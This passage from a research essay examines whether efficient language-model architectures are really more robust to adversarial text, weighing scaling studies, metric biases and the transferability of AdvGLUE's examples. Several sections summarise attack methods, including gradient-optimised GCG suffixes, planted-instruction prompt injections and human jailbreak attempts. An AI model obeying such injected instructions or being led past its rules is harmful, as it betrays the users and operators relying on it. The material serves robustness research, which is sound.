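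(ε/σ) √(nd/p).

Fitting n examples ordinarily takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd, where d is the count of numbers in each example. With 10,000 examples of 100 numbers each, the square root of nd/p is 10 for a model with p = 10,000 parameters and 1 for a model with a million.

The proof starts by bounding the chance that a single function with Lipschitz constant L fits random labels. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function stays close to its average on nearly all inputs, a property called isoperimetry. Such a function can't easily give 1 on half of the examples and −1 on the other half, and the chance that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². This means L must be at least about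 √(nd/p).

The theorem requires the inputs to be isoperimetric, or a mixture of groups that are. It also requires the parameters' magnitudes to stay below a limit that grows polynomially with n and d, and the model's output to vary smoothly with the parameters. Bubeck and Sellke measure error mainly by squared differences, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later work that covers common classification losses. The isoperimetry assumption matters more, because *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for general distributions a smooth fit may need only about n parameters, far fewer than the theorem requires. Nobody has shown that sentences, as a model represents them, satisfy isoperimetry.

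Bubeck and Sellke compared their result with an earlier experiment on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. In networks trained to resist attacks, accuracy under attack rose from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at around 3 million. The law would require between 1 and 10 million parameters if the images, which have 784 pixels each, effectively have only 15 to 150 dimensions. The usual rule of one parameter per example would require only tens of thousands. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative because they had to guess the effective dimension and the noise level.

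None of this favors one of Fan and Tao's models over another. The models have the same size and training data, so n and p are the same, and d depends at most on how one describes the text. The law also sets only a minimum steepness, so two models of the same size can both satisfy it even if one is a hundred times steeper than the other.

The law may not apply to these models, because it concerns only models that fit noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the law's conclusion. Fan and Tao may have done this, since they fine-tuned briefly and used early stopping. Pre-training used about 77 tokens per parameter, far too many for a model to memorize.

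The theorem applies more directly to models that are simpler because they have fewer parameters, such as DistilBERT. Training a small network to imitate a large one doesn't avoid the trade-off, because Bubeck and Sellke show that it can lower the minimum only by a factor that depends on the logarithm of the large network's size.

### Are larger language models more robust?

If fewer parameters made language models smoother in practice, small models should resist attacks better than large ones from the same family. Yang, Zheng and colleagues tested this on T5, OPT and Llama, three older families of transformers, in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned each model, then replaced words with similar ones chosen using the model's own gradient. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, for the smallest and largest model tested in each family.

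| Task | T5, 60M → 11B | OPT, 125M → 13B | Llama, 7B → 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 84.9 → 66.0 | 23.0 → 15.0 | 13.5 → 13.0 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 73.0 → 76.7 | 15.9 → 18.5 | 15.3 → 15.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 95.9 → 92.0 | 21.8 → 11.6 | 11.0 → 11.9 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 58.1 → 15.3 | 25.9 → 18.1 | 21.6 → 17.7 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 59.5 → 11.1 | 27.9 → 20.2 | 23.3 → 26.6 |

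In T5 and OPT, the largest model was more robust than the smallest on every task except SST-2. Even there the trend was uneven. The success rate against OPT fell to 10.4% at 6.7 billion parameters before rising to 18.5% at 13 billion. The two Llama models differed little. (Another table in the paper gives 47.5% instead of 66.0% for the largest T5 model on IMDB, which would make the benefit of size larger.)

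Model family mattered more than size. On IMDB, the attack succeeded 83.1% of the time against T5 with 770 million parameters and only 19.2% of the time against OPT with 350 million. Yang, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to architecture, since T5 has a separate encoder and OPT doesn't, but the two families' training data also differed. The researchers also attacked 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two models, which use simpler arithmetic, and the success rate changed by at most about one percentage point.

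In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested a much wider range of model sizes, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters in the Pythia family and from 0.5 to 14 billion in Qwen2.5. Their strongest attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text and uses the model's gradient to improve them over many rounds. They ran it separately for each text and model, so it adapts to the model under test.

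On IMDB, this attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no difference. For Qwen2.5, size seemed to help on two of the four classification tasks.

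Size had a clearer effect once Howe and colleagues added adversarial training. A few rounds cut the attacks' success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total. They were also better at resisting added tokens placed near the end of the text instead of at the very end. No model reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning.

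These results fit the idea that more parameters allow a model to become robust but don't make it robust on their own. Neither study found that smaller models were generally harder to attack, which the smoothness hypothesis would predict if "simpler" meant having fewer parameters. But both studies compare transformers of different sizes, so they can't show how replacing softmax attention affects robustness when size stays the same.

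### Does more computation per answer help?

A model can also use more or less computation to answer a question without changing its parameters or operations. Reasoning models do this by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Varying the number of steps tests whether a model becomes more fragile as it uses more computation, though this differs from reducing the computation in each operation, which is the second sense of "simpler".

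Zaremba and colleagues found mostly the reverse in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, they gave the models arithmetic problems along with text the models were supposed to ignore. An attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at a given attack length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the models read web pages with planted instructions.

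Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning the model was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, although the three levels in between hardly differed. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

Zaremba and colleagues report two patterns that complicate this. Extra reasoning didn't help against requests for harmful information when the rules were ambiguous, because the attacker could usually remove the obvious harmful intent and get a useful answer that arguably broke no rule. And in some of the arithmetic tests, attacks failed when the model did very little reasoning, succeeded more often when it did somewhat more, and failed again when it did a lot. The researchers think that with too little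 computation the model couldn't follow the pattern the attacker wanted it to copy. A weak model can therefore appear robust because it can't carry out the attacker's task. This could matter for efficient models too, but only in attacks that require the model to do something difficult, which mislabeling a film review does not.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and varied the reasoning length from 100 to 16,000 tokens. As its reasoning grew longer, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. Most models refused harmful requests about as often at every reasoning length.

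The result reversed when Wu and colleagues counted failures in the reasoning as well as in the final answer. The share of prompt injections that one 14-billion-parameter model resisted then fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. Each extra token gives the model another chance to write something harmful or secret. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 per token, it adds up to about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Wu and colleagues say this matters in practice only if the attacker can see the reasoning or if the reasoning can trigger actions, such as calls to outside tools.

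Extra computation also did much less against altered images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Zaremba and colleagues' tests, the success rate of one set of these attacks fell only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only if the model can still interpret the attacked input. They tested three models that read both images and text and had received different amounts of adversarial training. They optimized each image to make the model produce a chosen sentence, and measured how unlikely the model still was to produce that sentence after 300 optimization steps.

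Adding an instruction to ignore text in the image raised this measure from 12.4 to 21.1 in the model with the most adversarial training, but made almost no difference in the model with a medium amount. The attack succeeded outright against the model with no adversarial training. McDonald and colleagues conclude that extra computation helps models most when they are already robust.

None of these studies compared architectures. If the benefit does carry over to recurrent models, their low compute per token could help indirectly by allowing more reasoning within a fixed compute budget. This would help only if the saved compute were used for that extra reasoning.

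### Making a text model smoother on purpose

Averaging a classifier's answers over many randomly altered copies of a text can make the classifier smoother. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies this method, called randomized smoothing, for detectors of harmful prompts. In one version, each copy keeps some of the original tokens and replaces the rest with random ones.

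Suppose each token has a 10% chance of surviving in a copy. Changing one token affects only the roughly 10% of copies where it survives, so the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, can move by at most 0.1. If an attacker changes three tokens, at least one of them survives in about 27% of copies, so the average can move by at most about 0.27. A text with an average score of 0.8 would therefore stay above a threshold of 0.5 whatever the three new tokens were. This limit depends on the number of changed tokens rather than the distance between embeddings, so it covers whole-word replacements, however different the new word is from the old one.

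For a detector based on GPT-4o, Chen and colleagues could guarantee the result against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens per prompt. The guarantee is small, partly because a detector struggles to recognize a harmful request once random tokens have replaced much of it. It also doesn't depend on the detector having a simple architecture, because the method treats the detector as a black box. The method has to run the detector many times on each text to estimate its average result, so the smoother function here takes more computation than the original.

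## Do the gains only reflect lower clean accuracy?

The explanations based on gradients, memory and smoothness all depend on the more efficient models really being more robust. Fan and Tao measure robustness mainly by the accuracy degradation percentage (ADP), and a model can have a low ADP simply because it had little accuracy to lose. On clean text, GLA and MatMul-Free LM were on average about 1.6 and 1.7 points less accurate than Transformer++, so part of their apparent robustness could come from that difference.

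### How a poor classifier can look robust

A useless classifier can get a perfect score on both ADP and attack success rate (ASR). Suppose half of the reviews in a test set are positive and a classifier labels every review positive. Its accuracy is 50% on both the original and the altered text, so its ADP is 0. Its ASR is also 0 because its answer never changes, as long as the attack leaves the true labels unchanged. A classifier that guesses at random also has an ADP of 0, but its ASR is 50% because it gets half of its initially correct reviews wrong the second time.

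Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary. ADP and ASR leave out natural errors, which are the only errors the "positive" classifier makes.

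In Zhang and colleagues' example, the constant classifier even has a lower total robust error than one that has learned the correct labels. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, in narrow strips that are alternately negative and positive, and the attacker can move any input into the next strip. A classifier that has learned every strip is always right without an attack and always wrong under one, while the constant classifier is wrong half the time in both cases. This couldn't happen with adversarial text as defined here, because moving an input into the next strip changes its correct label.

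Most real models are somewhere between a perfect classifier and a guesser. Suppose a strong model can work out the answer for 80% of reviews and guesses the rest, for a clean accuracy of 90%. A weak model can work out only 40%, so its clean accuracy is 70%. An attack then turns a quarter of each model's worked-out answers into guesses. The strong model's accuracy falls to 80% and the weak model's to 65%. Both lost the same share of their worked-out answers, but the strong model's ADP is 11.1% and the weak model's is 7.1%.

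### Correcting for chance

One can remove this bias by dividing the drop by the accuracy above chance instead of the whole accuracy:

corrected drop = (clean accuracy − adversarial accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance accuracy).

With a chance accuracy of 50%, both models in the example have a corrected drop of 25%. The next table applies the formula to Fan and Tao's published accuracies, using a chance accuracy of 33.3% for MNLI and 50% for the other tasks. These chance accuracies assume that the labels in each task are equally common.

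| Corrected drop (%) | Transformer++ | GLA Transformer | MatMul-Free LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 73.4 | 64.4 | 70.4 |
| QQP | 13.5 | 6.3 | 10.8 |
| QNLI | 22.5 | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| MNLI | 16.7 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| Average | 31.5 | 23.3 | 26.5 |

The attacks look much more damaging on this scale, especially on SST-2, where Transformer++ lost almost three quarters of its advantage over guessing. But the comparison between models hardly changes. GLA's average loss is 27% smaller than Transformer++'s when measured by ADP and 26% smaller after the correction. For MatMul-Free LM, the figures are 18% and 16%. The three models' clean accuracies are too similar, and too far above chance, for guessing to explain much of the difference.

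Correcting for chance doesn't remove every effect of clean accuracy. If an attack lowers one model's accuracy from 90% to 70% and another's from 80% to 70%, the second has the smaller drop, with or without the correction. Yet the two are equally accurate under attack, and the first is more accurate on clean text.

### Splitting the gain

The difference between two models' drops in accuracy equals how much lower the efficient model's clean accuracy is plus how much higher its adversarial accuracy is. Only the second amount reflects more correct answers on adversarial text. The table, calculated from the published accuracies, shows both amounts in percentage points relative to Transformer++. The last row gives unweighted means of the four tasks.

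| Task | MatMul-Free LM: smaller drop = lower clean + higher adversarial | GLA: smaller drop = lower clean + higher adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.5 = 0.3 + 1.2 | 4.2 = 0.5 + 3.7 |
| QQP | 1.1 = 1.5 − 0.4 | 2.6 = 1.3 + 1.3 |
| QNLI | 2.1 = 1.6 + 0.5 | 3.0 = 1.9 + 1.1 |
| MNLI | 4.3 = 3.4 + 0.9 | 4.1 = 2.6 + 1.5 |
| Mean | 2.25 = 1.70 + 0.55 | 3.48 = 1.58 + 1.90 |

Lower clean accuracy accounts for about three quarters of MatMul-Free LM's smaller drop, leaving about half a percentage point unexplained. It accounts for 45% of GLA's smaller drop, but this figure depends heavily on SST-2. On the other three tasks together, lower clean accuracy accounts for 60% of GLA's smaller drop and 87% of MatMul-Free LM's.

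ASR seems to avoid the problem because it counts only inputs that a model first got right. The efficient models' advantage is much smaller on this measure. In relative terms, the attacks succeeded 3% less often against MatMul-Free LM and 10% less often against GLA than against Transformer++. Some of the reduction in the advantage comes from leaving out the human-written examples, to which ASR doesn't apply.

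But ASR can also favor a weaker model, because the inputs a stronger model gets right include more difficult ones. Suppose two models correctly label the same 80 easy reviews out of 100, and one also gets 5 borderline reviews right. An attack changes 8 of the easy answers in each model and 4 of the 5 borderline ones. The weaker model has an ASR of 8/80, or 10%, and the stronger one has 12/85, or 14%. The stronger model still has more correct answers after the attack, 73 to 72, and the two are equally robust on the 80 easy reviews.

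### GLA's score on the human-written examples

Lower clean accuracy can't explain 1.90 points of GLA's gain, which come from higher adversarial accuracy. By the earlier rough estimate, the human-written examples could account for all 1.90 points. GLA got 32.2% of those examples right and the other two models got about 17%, all below chance.

In the AdvGLUE test set, 360 of the human-written examples for these tasks have two possible labels and 387 have three, so guessing would get about 41% of them right. Fan and Tao may have used a different mix, but guessing would average at least 33.3% on any mix of the four tasks.

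The way the examples were built suggests which misleading cues the models may have followed. For one group, Wang and colleagues used sentences written to distract reading-comprehension systems. Each shares words with a question and looks like an answer to it, but the correct label is always "not answered". A model that treats shared words as a sign of an answer will get all of these wrong. If it relies on shared words less, or inconsistently, its score will rise even if it understands the sentences no better.

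Random guessing alone could produce the whole difference. Replacing 62% of Transformer++'s answers with random guesses would raise its expected score on the test set's mix of examples from 17.1% to 32.2%. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) makes the related point that when a model is right less than half the time, making its answers more stable under noise lowers its accuracy on noisy inputs, because this preserves more wrong answers than right ones.

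GLA may still have understood more of the sentences. Grouping its individual predictions by correct label and example source would help settle this. If GLA gained on the "not answered" examples but lost about as much on questions that the sentence does answer, it had probably only become less likely to predict "answered".

A better test would use pairs of examples in which the misleading cue points to the right label in one and the wrong label in the other. For example, "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying" could be paired with "I used to think this movie was annoying, but now I think it is perfect". Both are positive. A model that always follows the last opinion gets only one of them right. A model that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time, and one that understands the order of events gets both right nearly always. The share of pairs a model gets fully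 right would show whether it understands the sentences or just relies less on the cue.

### What would clean accuracy predict?

The split shows how much of the gain comes from lower clean accuracy, but not how accurate a model with GLA's clean accuracy would normally be under attack. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem for image classifiers, using 204 models trained on or tested with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

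They start with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a harder one, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the harder test, but its accuracy fell much further. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues plotted both scores for 78 standard models, which had no special training for robustness, and fitted a line β through them. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that line:

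ρ = accuracy on the harder test − β(accuracy on the standard test).

If models that score 80% on the standard test typically score 70% on a harder one, a model that scores 80% and 75% has an effective robustness of 5 points, the amount by which it beats the score predicted from its standard accuracy. Standard ImageNet accuracy almost perfectly predicted accuracy on a new set of photographs collected in the same way. Changing the architecture brought little improvement beyond what the higher standard accuracy predicted.

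Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the harder test after a model is modified. A modification can improve effective robustness and still make the model less accurate on that test. On nearby frames of the same video, adversarially trained models scored an average of 6.7 points above the line but 8.5 points below the ordinary models they were derived from. If replacing softmax attention counts as the modification, relative robustness is the gain in adversarial accuracy, which was 1.90 points for GLA and 0.55 points for MatMul-Free LM. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the two measures can favor different models. Among models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and text, the better performers tended to remain more accurate on imperfect data but lost accuracy faster after adjustment for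 their higher starting accuracy.

Calculating effective robustness requires knowing how much adversarial accuracy normally changes with clean accuracy. If one extra point of clean accuracy normally brings s extra points of adversarial accuracy, and we treat Transformer++ as typical, effective robustness is 1.90 + 1.58s points for GLA and 0.55 + 1.70s points for MatMul-Free LM.

| s | GLA Transformer | MatMul-Free LM |
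|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.33 | −1.15 |
| 0 | 1.90 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 14.50 | 14.15 |

Comparing drops assumes that s = 1, while comparing adversarial accuracies assumes that s = 0. If more accurate models usually do better on adversarial text too, the efficient models' adversarial scores are more impressive given their lower clean accuracy. If more accurate models usually do worse on adversarial text, the efficient models' lower clean accuracy explains some or all of their gain.

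Research on images doesn't settle which value of s is reasonable. In Taori and colleagues' tests on ordinary new photographs, s was positive. They also tested ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 model misclassified them. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance, and extra clean accuracy barely raised their scores. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

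Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, found the opposite relationship when they attacked 18 ImageNet models directly. The most accurate models generally needed the smallest alterations to an image before they gave a different answer. However, the line fitted to this trend used only the six models with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, and the others could be much less robust than it suggests. For example, AlexNet and a small MobileNet, a type of network designed for phones, had similar clean accuracies of 56.9% and 59.1%. AlexNet was the most robust of the 18, while the MobileNet was one of the most vulnerable despite its low accuracy and efficient design.

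Three language models aren't enough to estimate s for AdvGLUE. Only one of them, Transformer++, is a standard model, and a single point doesn't determine a line. Fitting the line to all three would assume that the efficient models' results are normal, which is what the line is meant to test. The two efficient models also have nearly the same clean accuracy, so it would be almost impossible to separate the effects of clean accuracy and architecture.

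Adding older models might not help much. ELECTRA and DeBERTa have almost the same clean average but differ by about 19 points on AdvGLUE. If other models vary this much, clean accuracy predicts adversarial accuracy too loosely to show that a 1.9-point lead is unusual. Taori and colleagues note that outside the tests they studied, the expected score may depend on other properties of a model, including its architecture.

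### Is there an inherent trade-off?

Perhaps a model has to give up some clean accuracy to become more robust. In that case, the lower clean accuracy of GLA and MatMul-Free LM could be a consequence of their robustness rather than a reason to doubt it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that such a trade-off exists for a simple kind of data.

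Each input is either positive or negative and has two kinds of features. One feature has the correct sign 95% of the time, and a small change can't reverse it. The others are each very weakly correlated with the correct label. For example, there could be 10,000 of them, each averaging 0.03 for positive inputs and −0.03 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of about 1. A single one is nearly useless, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is correct more than 99% of the time.

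An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 turns an average of 0.03 into −0.03. A classifier that relies on the weak features then gets fewer than 1% of inputs right, while one that uses only the reliable feature gets 95% right with or without the attack.

No classifier can avoid this choice. After the attack, a positive input whose reliable feature is correct looks just like an unaltered negative input whose reliable feature is wrong. Such misleading inputs make up 5% of the unaltered data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least four fifths of them right. It will then misclassify at least four fifths of the attacked inputs that look like them. At most a fifth of the remaining 95% can survive, which gives a maximum of 19%. In general, if the reliable feature is correct with probability p and clean accuracy is 1 − δ, accuracy under attack is at most

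δp / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 96% raises this limit from 19% to 76%, so a small loss of clean accuracy could allow a large gain in robustness. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes a similar conflict in practice, in which high accuracy often relies on correlations that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere. Discouraging a model from using these correlations can lower its ordinary test score.

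Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image data doesn't have this structure. In four datasets, they measured the distance between each image and the nearest image from another class. In CIFAR-10, no two training images from different classes were closer than 0.212, measured by the largest difference in any pixel value. A typical attack changes pixels by at most 0.031, so it can't move an image even halfway to another class.

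They then proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that makes no errors even when an attacker can move inputs by up to r. With two classes, one can use the score

f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class) / 2r.

A positive input has a score of at least 1. Moving it by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so the score falls by less than 1 and stays positive. The score is also smooth near the data, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. Tsipras and colleagues' data doesn't satisfy the condition because random variation makes the two classes overlap.

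Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seen in practice comes from current training methods. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, while the most robust method without further changes gave 84.5% and 48.6%. Robust methods tended to do much better on their training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, could improve both scores. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, one method rose from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and emphasizes the amount of training data.

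The proof that image classifiers can be both accurate and robust doesn't carry over directly to text, because changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a review. But adversarial text, as defined here, must keep its original label for human readers. If people can classify both the original and altered versions correctly, the task itself doesn't force a model to sacrifice accuracy on one for accuracy on the other. This condition roughly holds for AdvGLUE's automatically altered examples because people checked them.

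Neither side of this debate explains why one architecture should be more robust than another. Tsipras and colleagues' limit applies to every classifier, whether it uses softmax attention or a gated recurrence. Their paper and the one by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues mainly compare training methods. The latter mentions better architectures as a direction for future work, and its results on handwritten digits include two networks of different sizes. With ordinary training, the larger network was slightly more accurate on clean images (99.5% against 99.2%) and much more accurate under attack (86.0% against 59.8%), so a more robust architecture need not be less accurate on clean images.

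Fan and Tao trained all three models in the ordinary way. A trade-off would explain their results only if softmax attention makes a model rely more on fragile cues and those cues account for its higher clean accuracy. Their experiments don't test either claim.

### A fairer comparison

A better comparison would match the models' clean accuracy. Researchers could save Transformer++ at many points during fine-tuning, then compare GLA with the version with the same clean accuracy on each task. On MNLI, for example, they would use a version of Transformer++ that scores 76.2% instead of 78.8%.

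Stopping early could itself affect robustness, so it would help to weaken Transformer++ in another way too, such as fine-tuning it on fewer examples. Taori and colleagues found that training image models on a random subset of the data lowered their accuracy without changing their effective robustness. If the same is true of text, the weaker versions could also be used to measure how adversarial accuracy normally changes with clean accuracy, which would give the missing value of s.

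The comparison should also test each altered sentence alongside its original. AdvGLUE contains altered versions of only some of the sentences on which Fan and Tao measured clean accuracy, plus the human-written examples, which have no originals. Part of the measured drop may therefore come from testing the models on different sentences. With paired sentences, researchers could also report results for only those whose originals every model classified correctly. Su and colleagues did this with 327 images that all 18 of their models classified correctly, and the relationship between accuracy and robustness remained.

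Finally, the main result should be an absolute score, such as the share of pairs for which a model classifies both the original and the altered sentence correctly. A model can't improve this score by doing worse on clean text. The classifier that calls every review positive would get 50% instead of a perfect result, and Transformer++'s higher clean accuracy would raise its score wherever its answers stay correct after the attack.

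## Does a fixed test set favour unfamiliar architectures?

Even if GLA and MatMul-Free LM resisted AdvGLUE's examples better than Transformer++, they might not resist examples designed to fool them. Most of AdvGLUE's automatic attacks searched for sentences that fool BERT and RoBERTa, which are both transformers. A model with a different design may make different mistakes, so a test built from other models' mistakes could make it look more robust than it is.

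### Where AdvGLUE's examples come from

Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE using 14 kinds of attack. The table shows the number of examples in the hidden test set for the four tasks that Fan and Tao used.

| Kind of example | Methods | Examples | Selected for fooling the surrogates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed words | TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO, CompAttack | 2,378 | yes |
| Rewritten sentences | SCPN, T3, AdvFever | 624 | yes |
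| Added distractions | CheckList, StressTest | 925 | no such filter |
| Human-written | CheckList, StressTest, ANLI, AdvSQuAD | 747 | no such filter |

The word-level methods differ in where they get their replacements. TextBugger makes typos, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish". TextFooler looks for words with similar embeddings, BERT-ATTACK uses BERT to propose words that fit the context, and SememePSO takes substitutes from a database of word meanings. CompAttack combines these approaches and has full access to the surrogate model. StressTest, one of the distractions, appends phrases such as "and true is true".

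Wang and colleagues ran the attacks on sentences from GLUE's development sets, including all 872 SST-2 reviews. They then filtered the successful examples in four steps. The next table gives the percentage of word-level examples removed at each step.

| Task | Didn't fool all three surrogates | Changed too many words | Annotators disagreed | Annotators chose another label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
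| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

Poor transfer caused the largest loss, even though the surrogates were closely related. Between 41% and 64% of the examples that fooled one surrogate failed to fool the other two. Transfer to a model with gated recurrence could easily be worse.

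### How selection can distort a comparison

Suppose two models each misclassify 20% of all altered sentences, and their mistakes are unrelated. A researcher keeps only the sentences that fool the first model. On this set the first model scores 0% and the second scores 80%, although they are equally robust. If the second model had shared half of the first one's mistakes, it would have scored 50%. In general, a model's expected score on such a set is

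1 − P(the model errs, given that the surrogate errs),

which depends on how closely its mistakes match the surrogate's as well as on how many it makes.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with 18 transformers in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four ordinary test sets by removing the examples that simple classifiers could solve using one model's internal representations. They repeated this with each of the 18 models as the "adversary" and tested all the models on the remaining examples.

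Filtering with a stronger adversary generally left examples that were harder for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of adversary. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, when it and the adversary came from the same pre-trained model.

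Phang and colleagues selected existing sentences rather than altering them. Their results show that selection can change a ranking, but they tested no recurrent models, so the results don't show how much selection would help a model like GLA.

Wang and colleagues discuss the objection that a model could do well on AdvGLUE merely by making different errors from the surrogates. They reply that the transfer filter keeps examples that exploit weaknesses common to many models. They cite ELECTRA, which wasn't a surrogate but still scored lower on average than RoBERTa. However, ELECTRA fell behind only on MNLI and on RTE, a small entailment task. It matched RoBERTa on SST-2 and beat it by 4 to 5 points on QNLI and QQP. ELECTRA is also a transformer, so its results are weak evidence about transfer to other architectures.

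### Did selection raise all three models' scores?

Fan and Tao's three models averaged 72% to 74% on AdvGLUE, while the best average that Wang and colleagues report is DeBERTa's 60.9%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because DeBERTa's average comes from the hidden test set and includes RTE, on which it scored 79% and which Fan and Tao left out. It also counts QQP partly by F1, which combines missed and false matches. On the four shared tasks, using accuracy alone, the best model Wang and colleagues report is ALBERT with 58.8%. Transformer++ averaged 72.2%, so the gap widens to about 13 points.

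If selection caused this gap, Transformer++ should do unusually well only on the examples chosen because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa. The table compares its accuracy on word-level examples, which were chosen this way, with its accuracy on human-written ones, which mostly didn't come from a search against these models. The human-written figures for the older models are averages weighted by the number of examples of each type. The word-level figure for Transformer++ is a rough estimate from its attack success rate and clean accuracy.

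| Model | Word-level accuracy (%) | Human-written accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 32–46, depending on the attack | 17 |
| RoBERTa | 50–60 | 30 |
| DeBERTa | 63–75 | 42 |
| Transformer++ | about 80 | 17 |

Transformer++ did no better than BERT on the human-written examples but was about twice as accurate on the word-level ones. A selection effect would produce this pattern. Better pre-training could also make a model less sensitive to word changes, but it would probably have helped with the human-written sentences too.

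SST-2 doesn't fit this explanation. Transformer++ did worse there than the best older model, and selection doesn't explain why examples made for BERT would transfer well on SST-2's film reviews but poorly on the other tasks. Fan and Tao may also have used a different mix of examples.

### Could selection explain the ranking?

Transformer++, GLA and MatMul-Free LM all faced the same adversarial examples, which were made using other models. The selection of these examples can explain the three models' ranking only if the examples transferred less well to GLA and MatMul-Free LM than to Transformer++. This is plausible because Transformer++ uses softmax attention, as the surrogate models do.

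Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured how often attacks on one classifier also fooled another. Their 63 classifiers included LSTMs (an older kind of gated recurrent network), convolutional networks and three models of the BERT family. The table shows what percentage of the word-substitution attacks that succeeded against one type of model also fooled another when the task was sorting news by topic.

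| Examples made on | Fooled LSTMs | Fooled convolutional networks | Fooled BERT-type models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs | 44.8 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| Convolutional networks | 34.3 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| BERT-type models | 35.7 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

Examples made on BERT-type models fooled LSTMs about 10% less often than they fooled other BERT-type models. In Fan and Tao's comparison, attacks succeeded about 10% less often against GLA than against Transformer++, so an effect of this size would be enough to explain GLA's advantage on automatic attacks. The effect could be larger, because the LSTMs had much less pre-training than BERT and were probably easier to fool. But Transformer++ also differs from BERT, so it should have had some of the same advantage.

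Attacks can also transfer well between architectures. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports that attacks made for an LSTM cut a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14% to 51%. Yuan and colleagues found word replacements that fooled all 63 of their models, such as "preserve" for "keep" in a news story about tax cuts. They attribute such examples partly to biases in the training data, which models of any design can learn.

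Yuan and colleagues found that the way a model splits text into tokens affected transfer more than its architecture did. On the news task, one attack's transfer rate fell 29 points below its usual level when only the tokenization differed, and 20 points when only the architecture did. The three newer models probably split text differently from BERT, which could have raised all their scores. But if Transformer++ was the LLaMA-style baseline, it used the same tokenization as GLA, so tokenization can't explain the difference between those two.

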